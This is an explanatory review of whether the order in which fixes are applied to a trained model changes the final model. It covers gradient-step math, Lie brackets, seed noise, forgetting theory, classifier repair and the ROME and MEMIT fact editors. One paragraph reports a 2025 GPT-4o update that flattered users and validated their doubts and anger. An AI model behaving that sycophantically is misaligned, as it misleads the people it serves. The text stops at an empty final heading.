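# Does the order in which a model's failures are fixed change the final result?

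## What counts as a fix, and what counts as a different result?

When developers find a fault in an AI model, they usually correct it rather than train a new model from scratch. Faults come to light at different times, so developers correct the same model repeatedly. They might correct a wrong fact one month and a harmful habit the next, then remove private data at its owner's request. A *fix* is any change to a trained model meant to correct a particular failure. If two developers apply the same fixes to the same model with the same settings but in a different order, any difference the order causes between their final models is an *order effect*.

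People in several fields have studied versions of this question. In *continual learning*, researchers train one network on a series of tasks without full access to the earlier data. *Curriculum* researchers compare training in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, with training in a random order. Others edit single facts in language models, or remove data from them, and have found that later changes can behave differently from the first.

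### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that chain. A large language model has billions of them. The *loss* is a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some set of examples, so lower is better. For each weight, the *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A *gradient step* moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

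new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss at the old weights

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on the current weights, so the same example can change a model's weights in different directions depending on its earlier training.

*Pretraining* consists of a very large number of such steps on general text. *Fine-tuning* means further steps on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

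### Four kinds of fix

The narrowest fix is an edited fact. In *model editing*, a developer directly changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, without general retraining. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, President of, Donald Trump). An edit replaces the object and keeps the other two. A good edit passes three tests: the model recalls the new fact (reliability), still recalls it when the question is reworded (generalisation), and answers unrelated questions as before (locality). Sometimes an edit should also affect the answers to related questions. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Tim Cook the head of Apple,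 after which the model should also answer that he works at Apple.

Fine-tuning on corrected examples is a broader kind of fix. The developer collects cases the model got wrong, supplies the right outputs, and trains the model on them.

A whole stage of *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, can also be a fix. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Other developers add preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses where a person prefers one to the other. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, usually takes one of these forms.

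The last kind of fix is deletion, or *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data.

All four act on the same weights, which also hold the model's other abilities. *Interference* is the damage that one fix does to another fix, or to existing abilities, because they share those weights. Its severe form is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Some methods try to avoid interference by confining each fix to a *null space*, the directions in which the weights can change without altering the outputs for a chosen set of inputs.

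### One after another, or all at once

*Sequential editing* applies edits one at a time or in small groups, each to the model that the previous ones left behind. Chen and colleagues write it as a chain of functions,

f\* = Editₙ ∘ … ∘ Edit₂ ∘ Edit₁(f),

where f is the original model and the rightmost edit comes first. Functions in a chain do not generally commute, any more than squaring a number and then adding one gives the same answer as adding one and then squaring.

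A *joint fix*, which the model-editing literature calls batch editing, solves for all the fixes at once from the original model. Because it has no order, it is the natural baseline for a sequence of fixes. The distinction is slightly less clear with fine-tuning, because a developer who mixes all the corrected examples together still trains the model on them in a shuffled order, though no fix comes systematically first.

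Fixes can also interact in ways that don't depend on their order. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to its GPT-4o model that had each looked beneficial alone. The combined model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting this behaviour. OpenAI did not report comparing different orders, so the episode isn't evidence of an order effect, but it is a good reason to doubt that the effects of fixes simply add up.

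### Three senses of "different"

Two final models can differ in their weights, in their measured behaviour, or in how they respond to the next round of training. They can differ in some of these ways but not others.

Different weights alone are very weak evidence of a different result. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the standard example, in which swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same. The two networks also stay equivalent after further gradient steps on the same data.

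Most studies report measured behaviour, which is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. OpenAI's behavioural evaluations of the faulty GPT-4o update generally looked good because no deployment test tracked sycophancy.

The least familiar sense of "different result" is a different response to further training, which a model with only two weights can show. The model has weights a and b, and its output for input x is a × b × x. Models A and B below give the same output for every input. Each then takes one training step on a single example, with input 1 and target 2, using the loss ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for a is (ab − 2)b and the gradient for b is (ab − 2)a, so the update to each weight depends on the size of the other.

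| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) before | 1, 1 | 2, 0.5 |
| Output for x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after one step | 1.1, 1.1 | 2.05, 0.7 |
| Output for x = 1 after | 1.21 | 1.435 |

No test of behaviour could have told A from B beforehand, yet the same lesson moved B about twice as far.

Large models contain the same kind of product, including in the attention layers of transformers, the network design behind most language models. Doubling one matrix there and halving its partner leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the first matrix's gradient and doubles the second's. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled a sentiment classifier this way, confirmed that its predictions had not changed, and pruned both versions with the same gradient-guided method, which deletes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. One pruned model scored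 94.84% and the other 50.92%, close to chance. This was the most extreme of 14 such comparisons, and the rescaling was artificial.

Ordinary training can also leave hidden differences between models. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed varying amounts of music-related text into the pretraining of small language models, then trained all of them on that text until they stopped improving. The models reached nearly the same loss on music, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, those with early exposure to the music text had forgotten less of it. These models had also trained on more music text overall, so the team ran another experiment with the total held fixed. Early exposure still improved retention, but the models scored worse before the chemistry training. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and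 OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that checkpoints of similar accuracy gained very different amounts from the same later reinforcement learning.

Measured behaviour is probably all that matters to someone who plans to make only two fixes, but if they expect to keep fixing the model for years, how it responds to further training may matter more. Few studies of fix order test that response.

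### A fair test of order

In a fair test, every run starts from the same model and applies the same fixes, with the same settings and total amount of training, so that only the order varies. The tester scores every fix and the model's general abilities after the last fix is applied, because a score taken right after each fix would miss anything that later fixes broke.

Researchers who compare a sequence of fixes with a joint fix can mistake the effect of restarting the optimiser for an effect of order. The optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into steps, usually keeps running averages of past gradients and follows a schedule of learning rates. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, cautions that training in stages is not mathematically the same as one uninterrupted run, because its scripts begin each stage with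 a new optimiser and schedule.

A test of how models respond to further training also needs to match their scores first. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a behaviour into a model, trained it out again, and searched step by step for the checkpoint whose score was within 0.005 of its original level on the paper's safety measure before retraining the behaviour. Because the model had no head start in its score, any speed-up had to come from a trace left by the earlier training.

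Each order also needs several runs with different random seeds. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines how the training examples are shuffled and the starting values of any newly added weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

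They also worked out how many seeds a comparison would need. To detect a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level with a 90% chance of success, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each arm needs about

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per arm and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. By the same formula, an order effect of a single point would take around 400 runs for each order. Five fixes have 120 possible orders, so nobody is going to test them all this way. The value of σ is itself shaky, because three runs fix it only to somewhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Some behaviours were much steadier: the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words across the three seeds, so an order effect on a measure like that should be far cheaper to detect.

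Safety scores can also vary with the random seed. In the worst case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning could be 0.73 or 0.82. On standard language tasks, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports large variance in accuracy over five seeds, and no seed was reliably better than the rest, including the popular 42.

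Shuffling alone can produce most of this noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the spread in final loss across sets of five models. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Starting every run from the same model, as a test of fixes does, therefore still leaves much of the noise. The method in *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures what remains by training several models that differ only in data order, averaging each one's score over its last few checkpoints, and taking the standard deviation of those averages. Differences between orders of fixes have to be large relative to that standard deviation to count as different results.

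### Why small disturbances grow

Using the same seed for every order may not cancel out luck. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with every source of randomness held fixed. When neither copy was changed, the two stayed identical to the end. Changing even a single weight at the very start of training made them diverge.

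The main measure was the *loss barrier*, the largest rise in loss along a straight line from one final set of weights to the other. A barrier near zero suggests that both models are in the same valley of the loss, and a high one suggests that they are in separate valleys. Reordering the hidden units to align the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the networks were probably not the same function with their units in a different order. Their internal representations also diverged. Yet test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the training settings in this part of the study, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

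Two runs that apply the same fixes in different orders already differ in far more than one weight after the first fix. A shared seed gives both runs the same data shuffles, but it cannot make those shuffles affect them in the same way.

Sensitivity falls quickly, though. A nudge 0.5% of the way through training did much less, and by the halfway point only a very large one, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Kwok and colleagues also found more stability with more examples per batch, a longer warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually), and wide, shallow networks. Combining a longer warm-up with a wide, shallow network helped further but didn't remove the instability at the start. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, which is encouraging because fixes are made to pretrained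 networks, but their stability varied a good deal from task to task.

### Path dependence, and some early guesses

*Path dependence* means that the final model depends on the route training took, not only on the data it saw. Order effects are one form of it, and variation between seeds is another. A training process can have a large order effect but vary little between seeds, or the reverse.

Much of the early discussion was on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, and was openly speculative. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They distinguished several meanings of the phrase, including variance across runs and sensitivity to early interventions, and supposed without proof that these go together. They argued that path dependence would be high if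 features learned early removed the pressure to learn alternatives, and low if late reorganisations erased whatever had formed before. They were mostly agnostic about which is the case. One commenter observed that low path dependence is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

*Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, which its author says took less than a day's thought, guesses that path dependence is low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning. Its reasoning, which is plausible but not backed by any experiment, is that a model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data. If the first few correct answers happen to use British spelling, training rewards the spelling along with the correctness, so the model uses British spelling more often and is rewarded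 for it again.

A third post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, guesses that models pretrained closer to convergence, the point where more training stops helping, fine-tune more consistently. It based this on separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model, which often ended in different valleys, while runs of the similar but longer-trained RoBERTa did not. Kwok and colleagues later fine-tuned checkpoints of the same BERT model saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint was the least stable. OLMo, a newer language model with a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining in some cases, though their image classifiers did follow the predicted pattern. The guess looks wrong as a general rule for language models, so repeated seeds are still needed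 when the starting model has had a long pretraining.

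## Why can swapping two fixes produce a different model?

The forum post *the training example lie bracket* points out that an ideal learner would end up with the same predictions whatever order its examples came in. A neural network's predictions depend on the order because the first fix changes the weights that the second starts from. The second fix then makes a different change from the one it would have made alone.

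### A model with two weights

For example, a model might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Both weights start at 0. Fix A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), so w₁ must equal 1. Fix B requires an output of 4 for the input (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ must equal 4. Each fix makes the smallest change to the weights that meets its requirement.

If fix A comes first, it moves the weights to (1, 0). The output for B's input is then 1, which is 3 too low, and the smallest correction adds 1.5 to each weight. The weights end at (2.5, 1.5). Fix B now works, but the output for A's input is 2.5 instead of 1.

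If B comes first, it moves the weights to (2, 2), and A then lowers w₁ to 1, leaving the model at (1, 2). Fix A works, but the output for B's input is 3 when it should be 4.

A joint fix would produce the weights (1, 3), which satisfy both fixes. Applying the fixes one at a time doesn't produce these weights in either order, because each fix accounts only for its own input.

Repeating the two fixes reduces the remaining error. Applying A again to the model at (2.5, 1.5) gives (1, 1.5), and then applying B again gives (1.75, 2.25), which leaves an error of 0.75 on A. Another round halves the error to 0.375, and further rounds keep halving it as the weights approach (1, 3). Repeating B then A leads to the same weights.

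### One gradient step on each fix

Large models usually learn through many small gradient steps, but the same thing happens at each one. Let θ be the starting weights, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two fixes' losses at θ. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians of those losses, which are their matrices of second derivatives. A Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so if the weights move by a small amount d, B's gradient changes by about H_B d.

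A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. The step on B then uses a gradient of about g_B − ηH_B g_A, where it would have used g_B if it had come first. Adding up the two steps in each order gives

θ(A then B) = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + smaller terms

θ(B then A) = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B + smaller terms

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + smaller terms.

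The terms in η are the same in both orders, so they cancel. H_B g_A reflects how much a step on A changes B's gradient, and H_A g_B reflects how much a step on B changes A's. Only the difference between these two terms matters, so two fixes can change each other's gradients substantially and still give the same result in either order.

Mathematicians call H_B g_A − H_A g_B a *Lie bracket*. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, showed that it appears when a network takes successive steps on two tasks, and conjectured that it may be linked to catastrophic forgetting. According to *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026), the formula requires the losses to be smooth near the starting weights and the steps to be small enough. Under these conditions, the leftover terms shrink at least as fast as η³.

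In the two-weight model, let each loss be half the squared error. At (0, 0), g_A is (−1, 0) and g_B is (−4, −4). Multiplying by the Hessians gives H_B g_A = (−1, −1) and H_A g_B = (−4, 0), so the bracket, which is their difference, is (3, −1). With η = 0.1, A then B leads to (0.49, 0.39), and B then A leads to (0.46, 0.40). The gap is (0.03, −0.01), which is exactly η² times the bracket because the Hessians of a linear model with squared error are constant.

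The formula also works in real language models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, took one step on each of two language tasks, in both orders, and compared the measured gap with the formula's prediction. Across seven models with 160 million to 7 billion weights, the median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. The learning rate at which order began to matter, with the gap reaching a tenth of the total distance moved, ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05 depending on the model and the pair of tasks.

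Those runs trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko instead trained all the weights of three smaller models, sensitivity to order was typically about four times higher, and in one case 60 times higher.

This comparison used the same training examples for the prediction and the updates. In a harder test on four other models, the researchers computed the bracket from one sample of examples and made the updates with another. The predicted direction of the gap was then almost unrelated to the actual one. The median cosine between them was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When both used the same sample, it was 0.9987. Most pairs of tasks in this test needed step sizes outside the planned range, so the result doesn't clearly refute the formula. Still, there is much better evidence that the formula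 explains a gap than that it can predict one in advance.

### From one step to a whole fix

Halving the learning rate halves each step but cuts the gap to a quarter, so the order of two very small steps hardly matters. But a fix usually takes many steps, and the gaps add up. If each fix takes three steps, changing the order from AAABBB to BBBAAA takes nine swaps of neighbouring steps. With k steps per fix, it takes k² swaps, and each changes the result by roughly η² times the bracket. The total gap is therefore about (kη)² times the bracket, as long as the weights stay close to where they started. In the two-weight model, ten steps on each fix at a learning rate of 0.01 leave a gap of (0.026, −0.009), about 87 times the gap after one step on each.

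Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, prove a continuous version of this rule. If training spends time t₁ on one dataset and t₂ on another, the gap is approximately t₁t₂ times the bracket when both times are short. In the two-weight model, the rule holds even for complete fixes. Fix A amounts to one gradient step of size 1 and fix B to one of size ½, so the formula gives ½ × (3, −1) = (1.5, −0.5), which is exactly the difference between (2.5, 1.5) and (1, 2).

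A lower learning rate therefore does little to reduce the gap if the developer makes up for it with more steps. Smaller fixes do reduce the gap, but they correct less. If A and B each make half their usual correction, the gap falls to a quarter, but the output for B's input ends at 2.25 or 2, well short of 4. Alternating single steps on A and B avoids this trade-off. Reversing the order within every pair of steps takes only k swaps, so for a given total amount of training, the gap shrinks as the learning rate does.

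The one-step formula becomes less reliable over long runs. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. In 1,020 trials on a small Llama model, where guessing would be right half the time, the prediction was right 93.0% of the time after one step on each dataset, 81.5% after 20 steps and 65.3% after 50.

Order can still matter long after the formula stops being accurate. Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on equal amounts of English and Russian. They gave one language the larger share of the data for 4,000 steps, then gave the other the larger share for another 4,000. Compared with an even mix throughout, the model generally did better on the language it saw more of at the end and worse on the other. The changes in loss were small, between 0.004 and 0.035.

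So far the calculations have assumed plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with AdamW or another optimiser that keeps running averages of gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages generally make the order effect proportional to η, which is much larger than η² when steps are small. An early gradient stays in the average and keeps moving the weights during later steps. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, then over two steps the first gradient is multiplied by a total of 0.19 and the second by 0.10. Swapping them therefore changes the result even if neither step alters the other's gradient.

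This probably helps explain why Sweeney's order predictor was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps with AdamW. Restarting the optimiser for each fix should avoid this extra effect, because no average carries over from one fix to the next.

### When order matters and when it doesn't

Two fixes can be compatible but interfere, contradict each other, or have no effect on each other. The table shows the final weights for different fix B inputs. Fix A still requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0).

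| Fix B | A then B | B then A | Joint fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible: output 4 for (1, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Contradictory: output 4 for (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | None satisfies both |
| No contact: output 4 for (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

When two compatible fixes share weights, one can damage the other even though a solution to both exists. A developer who had both inputs at once could find that solution and avoid the damage.

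No method can satisfy contradictory fixes. The later fix overrides the earlier one, and repeating them moves w₁ back and forth between 1 and 4. A joint fix that minimised the total squared error would set w₁ to 2.5, which is wrong for both. Sometimes the developer wants the later fix to override the earlier one, for example when a company appoints a new head and the model's old answer is out of date. A test that counted this as interference would penalise the model for learning the update.

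Two fixes give the same result in either order if neither changes the model's output for the other's input. In the table, A changes only w₁ and B only w₂, but fixes can meet this condition even when they change all the same weights. With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), each fix changes both weights, yet correcting the output for one input leaves the output for the other unchanged. The inputs only have to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

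This follows from the bracket. For a linear model with one example per fix, it equals

(x_A · x_B)(e_A x_B − e_B x_A),

where x is a fix's input and e is the starting output minus the required output. The dot product x_A · x_B multiplies the matching entries of the two inputs and adds the results. It is zero for orthogonal inputs, so the whole gap disappears.

### How bad forgetting can get

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory for linear models with any number of weights and tasks, where a task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs. They assumed that infinitely many sets of weights fit each task and that at least one set fits every task, so the tasks can't contradict each other.

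When gradient descent fits such a model to a new task until no error remains, it stops at the nearest weights that satisfy the task. Each fit is therefore a perpendicular *projection* of the current weights onto the set of all weights that satisfy the task. In the two-weight example, those sets are the lines w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 4, which cross at the joint fix, (1, 3).

If w\* is the joint solution (the one closest to zero, if there are several), each fit obeys

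new weights − w\* = P(old weights − w\*),

where P is the projection onto the null space of the new task's inputs. A projection can't make a vector longer, so no fit ever moves the weights further from the joint solution. When B broke A in the example, the distance to (1, 3) actually fell from 3 to about 2.1. A developer who checked only A would have seen damage while the model was getting closer to satisfying both fixes.

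Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. With two tasks, forgetting is guaranteed to be zero for any correct outputs only if every *principal angle* between the tasks is 0° or 90°. Principal angles compare the directions that the two sets of inputs cover. If each task has one input, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between the two inputs.

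The inputs in the two-weight example are 45° apart, the angle that can leave the most forgetting after a single pass. Each further round multiplies the error by the square of the angle's cosine, which is ½ at 45°. More similar inputs cause less damage at first, but the damage takes more rounds to repair. At 13°, each round removes only about 5% of the error, and after ten rounds roughly this angle can leave the most forgetting.

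A model trained on many tasks in a single pass can forget almost everything it learned from the earlier ones. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which neighbouring tasks are so similar that each fit barely moves the weights towards a solution that fits them all. Most of the tasks are close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last, so the final fit leaves large errors on nearly all the earlier tasks.

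This result depends on the order of the tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that if a model learns T compatible tasks once each in random order, expected forgetting falls at least as fast as 1/T^¼, up to a constant. This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many tasks. But it also applies to the tasks in the bad sequences, so when there are enough tasks, the same set can cause near-total forgetting in one order and very little, on average, in a random order.

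Repeating the tasks also prevents catastrophic forgetting. The 2022 paper showed that when T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after k fits is at most T²/√k once more than T cycles have passed. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a bound for tasks drawn at random with repetition. This bound falls as 1/k, the best possible rate. Schliserman and Koren credit Dereziński and Dong with proving it first, also in 2026.

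That newer result gives unrestrained fitting a 1/k guarantee, which weakens one argument for restraining each fit. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) reached the 1/k rate by restraining each successive fit more strongly, when the best bound for unrestrained fitting was only 1/k^¼. The rates no longer favour restraint, although it may still help in particular cases.

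### What carries over to deep networks

The linear theory applies most directly to networks whose weights barely move during training. When the changes are small enough, a smooth network's output is roughly linear in its weights, and researchers call this kind of training *lazy*. In 2022 Evron and colleagues noted that results for linear regression also apply to deep networks in this regime. The theory then uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights in place of the input, so two prompts that look unrelated can interfere if their gradients overlap.

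Ordinary training often moves the weights much further and changes the features the network computes. Fixes that start out orthogonal may then not stay orthogonal. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of feature learning in image classifiers that learned several tasks in turn. Forgetting was low in lazy networks, whose features change little, but rose sharply once feature learning passed a threshold that depended on how similar the tasks were. Making a network wider reduced forgetting only when it also reduced feature learning.

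Theory for this kind of training is still limited. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives bounds on forgetting in two-layer networks, but only for the lazy regime. Schliserman and Koren mention a 2026 extension of continual-learning theory to deep networks.

Small networks show the same close link between forgetting and order as the two-weight example. In that example, A then B leaves an error of 1.5 on A, and B then A leaves none, so the amount the model forgets about A equals the difference in its error on A between the two orders. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders and found rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between forgetting and the order effect on A. Kwapong acknowledges that this is close to true by construction, because a network that learns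 A last will naturally do well on A.

It was less obvious that the bracket would predict the order effect in a full training run. Kwapong compared its average size over the first 20 steps on B with the order effect after several hundred steps. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.83 when the networks had learned A well. In a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, it was 0.03 in one set-up and 0.29 in another. Such a network still has a large gradient on A, so a step on B can do damage directly, even without curvature.

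In a linear model, repeating compatible fixes brings both orders to the same joint solution, but this doesn't necessarily happen in a deep network. A deep network may have many separate solutions, and the curvature of its loss changes as the weights move, so the two orders may reach different ones.

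## Do later fixes undo earlier ones?

In the two-weight model, one fix damaged the other because both changed w₁. A large network has billions of weights, so two fixes might not interfere with each other. Researchers can check this by testing each fix right after they apply it and again after the last one. If earlier fixes fail the final test more often than later ones, a fix's place in the order affects whether it lasts, even if the same number of fixes would last in any order.

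### Repairing image classifiers

Some early evidence comes from work on repairing image classifiers between 2019 and 2023, which is now mostly of historical interest. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a program that corrects a classifier by changing a handful of its weights. Arachne considers only the weights that feed the final layer and gives each one two scores on the misclassified images. The first is the gradient, and the second is the weight multiplied by the activity of the neuron before it, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradients, then drops any weight that scores lower than another on both measures. With five images to repair, about five weights remained on average.

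Arachne then searches for better values for those weights with a method called particle swarm optimisation. A hundred candidate settings move through the space of possible values, and each one drifts towards the best setting it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The search tries to maximise

(repaired + 1) / (loss on the failures + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on the protected images + 1),

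where *repaired* is the number of failures that now come out right, and *intact* is the number of protected images that still do. The protected images are 200 training images that the classifier got right before the repair.

To imitate a model in use, Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to repair a fully trained classifier's errors on 20 photographs, one at a time in random order. Arachne fixed 15 of the errors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the training images and from 72.3% to 70.0% on separate validation images. The decline was uneven, with the tenth attempt raising validation accuracy by 0.28 points and the 18th lowering it by 0.64.

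These figures show gradual damage to the classifier's existing abilities, but they don't show whether the first repaired photograph was still classified correctly after the last repair. Arachne's score protected only images from the training set, which did not include the repaired photographs. The experiment also tested only one repair order.

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool meant to limit the damage by using copies of the model saved during training. The tool compares the last two copies on held-out images to find which images went from wrong to right in the final round of training and which went from right to wrong. It changes only weights that moved a lot in that round and strongly affect the images that got worse, leaving alone any that also strongly affect the images that got better.

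When repairing one common confusion, such as cats labelled as dogs, NeuRecover broke at most about 2% of previously correct answers, while Arachne broke 0.7% to 24% and retraining broke 2% to 13%. But NeuRecover repaired only 2% to 12% of the targeted errors, compared with 9% to 70% for Arachne.

A repair method that breaks even a small share of right answers can do more harm than good, because a good classifier has many more right answers than wrong ones. In a more general test, one traffic-sign classifier started with about 12,156 right answers and 474 wrong ones. NeuRecover repaired 13.4% of the errors and broke 1.7% of the right answers, or about 64 repairs and 204 new errors, so accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

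A follow-up suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023), a team at Fujitsu tried to repair a classifier of car images without breaking any of its correct predictions. They used a simplified version of NeuRecover, because nobody had saved the training history, and ran 66 combinations of settings ten times each. Some runs avoided all breakage for front and back views, but none did for partly hidden cars. When the team required no breakage on either the training or the test images, the number of repairs fell to around 0 or 1.

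Nakagawa and colleagues also found that the search favoured easy cases, since every repair raised the score by the same amount. Doubling the number of protected images from 500 to 1,000 led to more breakage, probably because each broken image then lowered the score by only half as much.

### How an editor stores a fact

Work on language models shows more clearly how one fix overwrites another, because some editing methods use an explicit formula for the change in weights. These *locate-then-edit* methods find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, then change the weights there.

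Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located those layers by adding noise to the subject of a statement, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model lost the answer. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers had a large effect while the model processed the last token of the subject. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

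Their method, ROME, treats one matrix W in such a layer as a store of keys and values. The *key* k is the list of numbers that reaches W when the model processes the subject's last token, and the *value* is the output, Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the Space Needle's key, searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that the key produces this value:

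new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. It steers the change away from directions that are common among those keys. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v, so the edit always succeeds in that layer.

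ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between their wanted and present values, the change is

new W = W + RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is a scaled-up version of C, typically 15,000 times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. With a larger C₀, the edit preserves old knowledge better but fits the new facts less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the language model GPT-J.

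*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two ways of pursuing the same objective, storing new associations while preserving old ones. ROME requires an exact fit to the new fact. MEMIT minimises the total squared error, so its fit can be partial.

### What a second edit does to the first

Suppose ROME has stored value v₁ under key k₁, leaving the weights at W₁, and then stores v₂ under k₂. By the formula above, the layer's output for the first key becomes

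v₁ + s(v₂ − W₁k₂), where s = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂.

The number s measures how far the keys overlap. If s is 0, the second edit doesn't change the first answer. If the keys are identical, s is 1 and the output becomes v₂, so the second edit completely replaces the first. For values in between, the damage to the first answer depends on both s and how large a change the second edit needed.

The two-weight model is a special case in which C is the identity matrix, the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the values are 1 and 4. Here s is ½ and the second edit must close a gap of 3, so the first output moves from 1 to 2.5, as it did when fix B followed fix A.

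MEMIT makes a smaller change than ROME. When it stores a single fact in a single layer, it closes only a/(1 + a) of the gap, where a = k₂ᵀC₀⁻¹k₂, and it shifts the first answer by the same fraction of ROME's shift. If a is 9, both the change to the second answer and the shift in the first are 90% of what ROME would produce.

When MEMIT stores two facts together, both keys are in K, so the solution accounts for both. If it stores them one after the other, the first key is no longer in K during the second edit. Unless the developer adds that key to C₀, nothing specifically protects the first fact from the second edit.

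### Several facts about one subject

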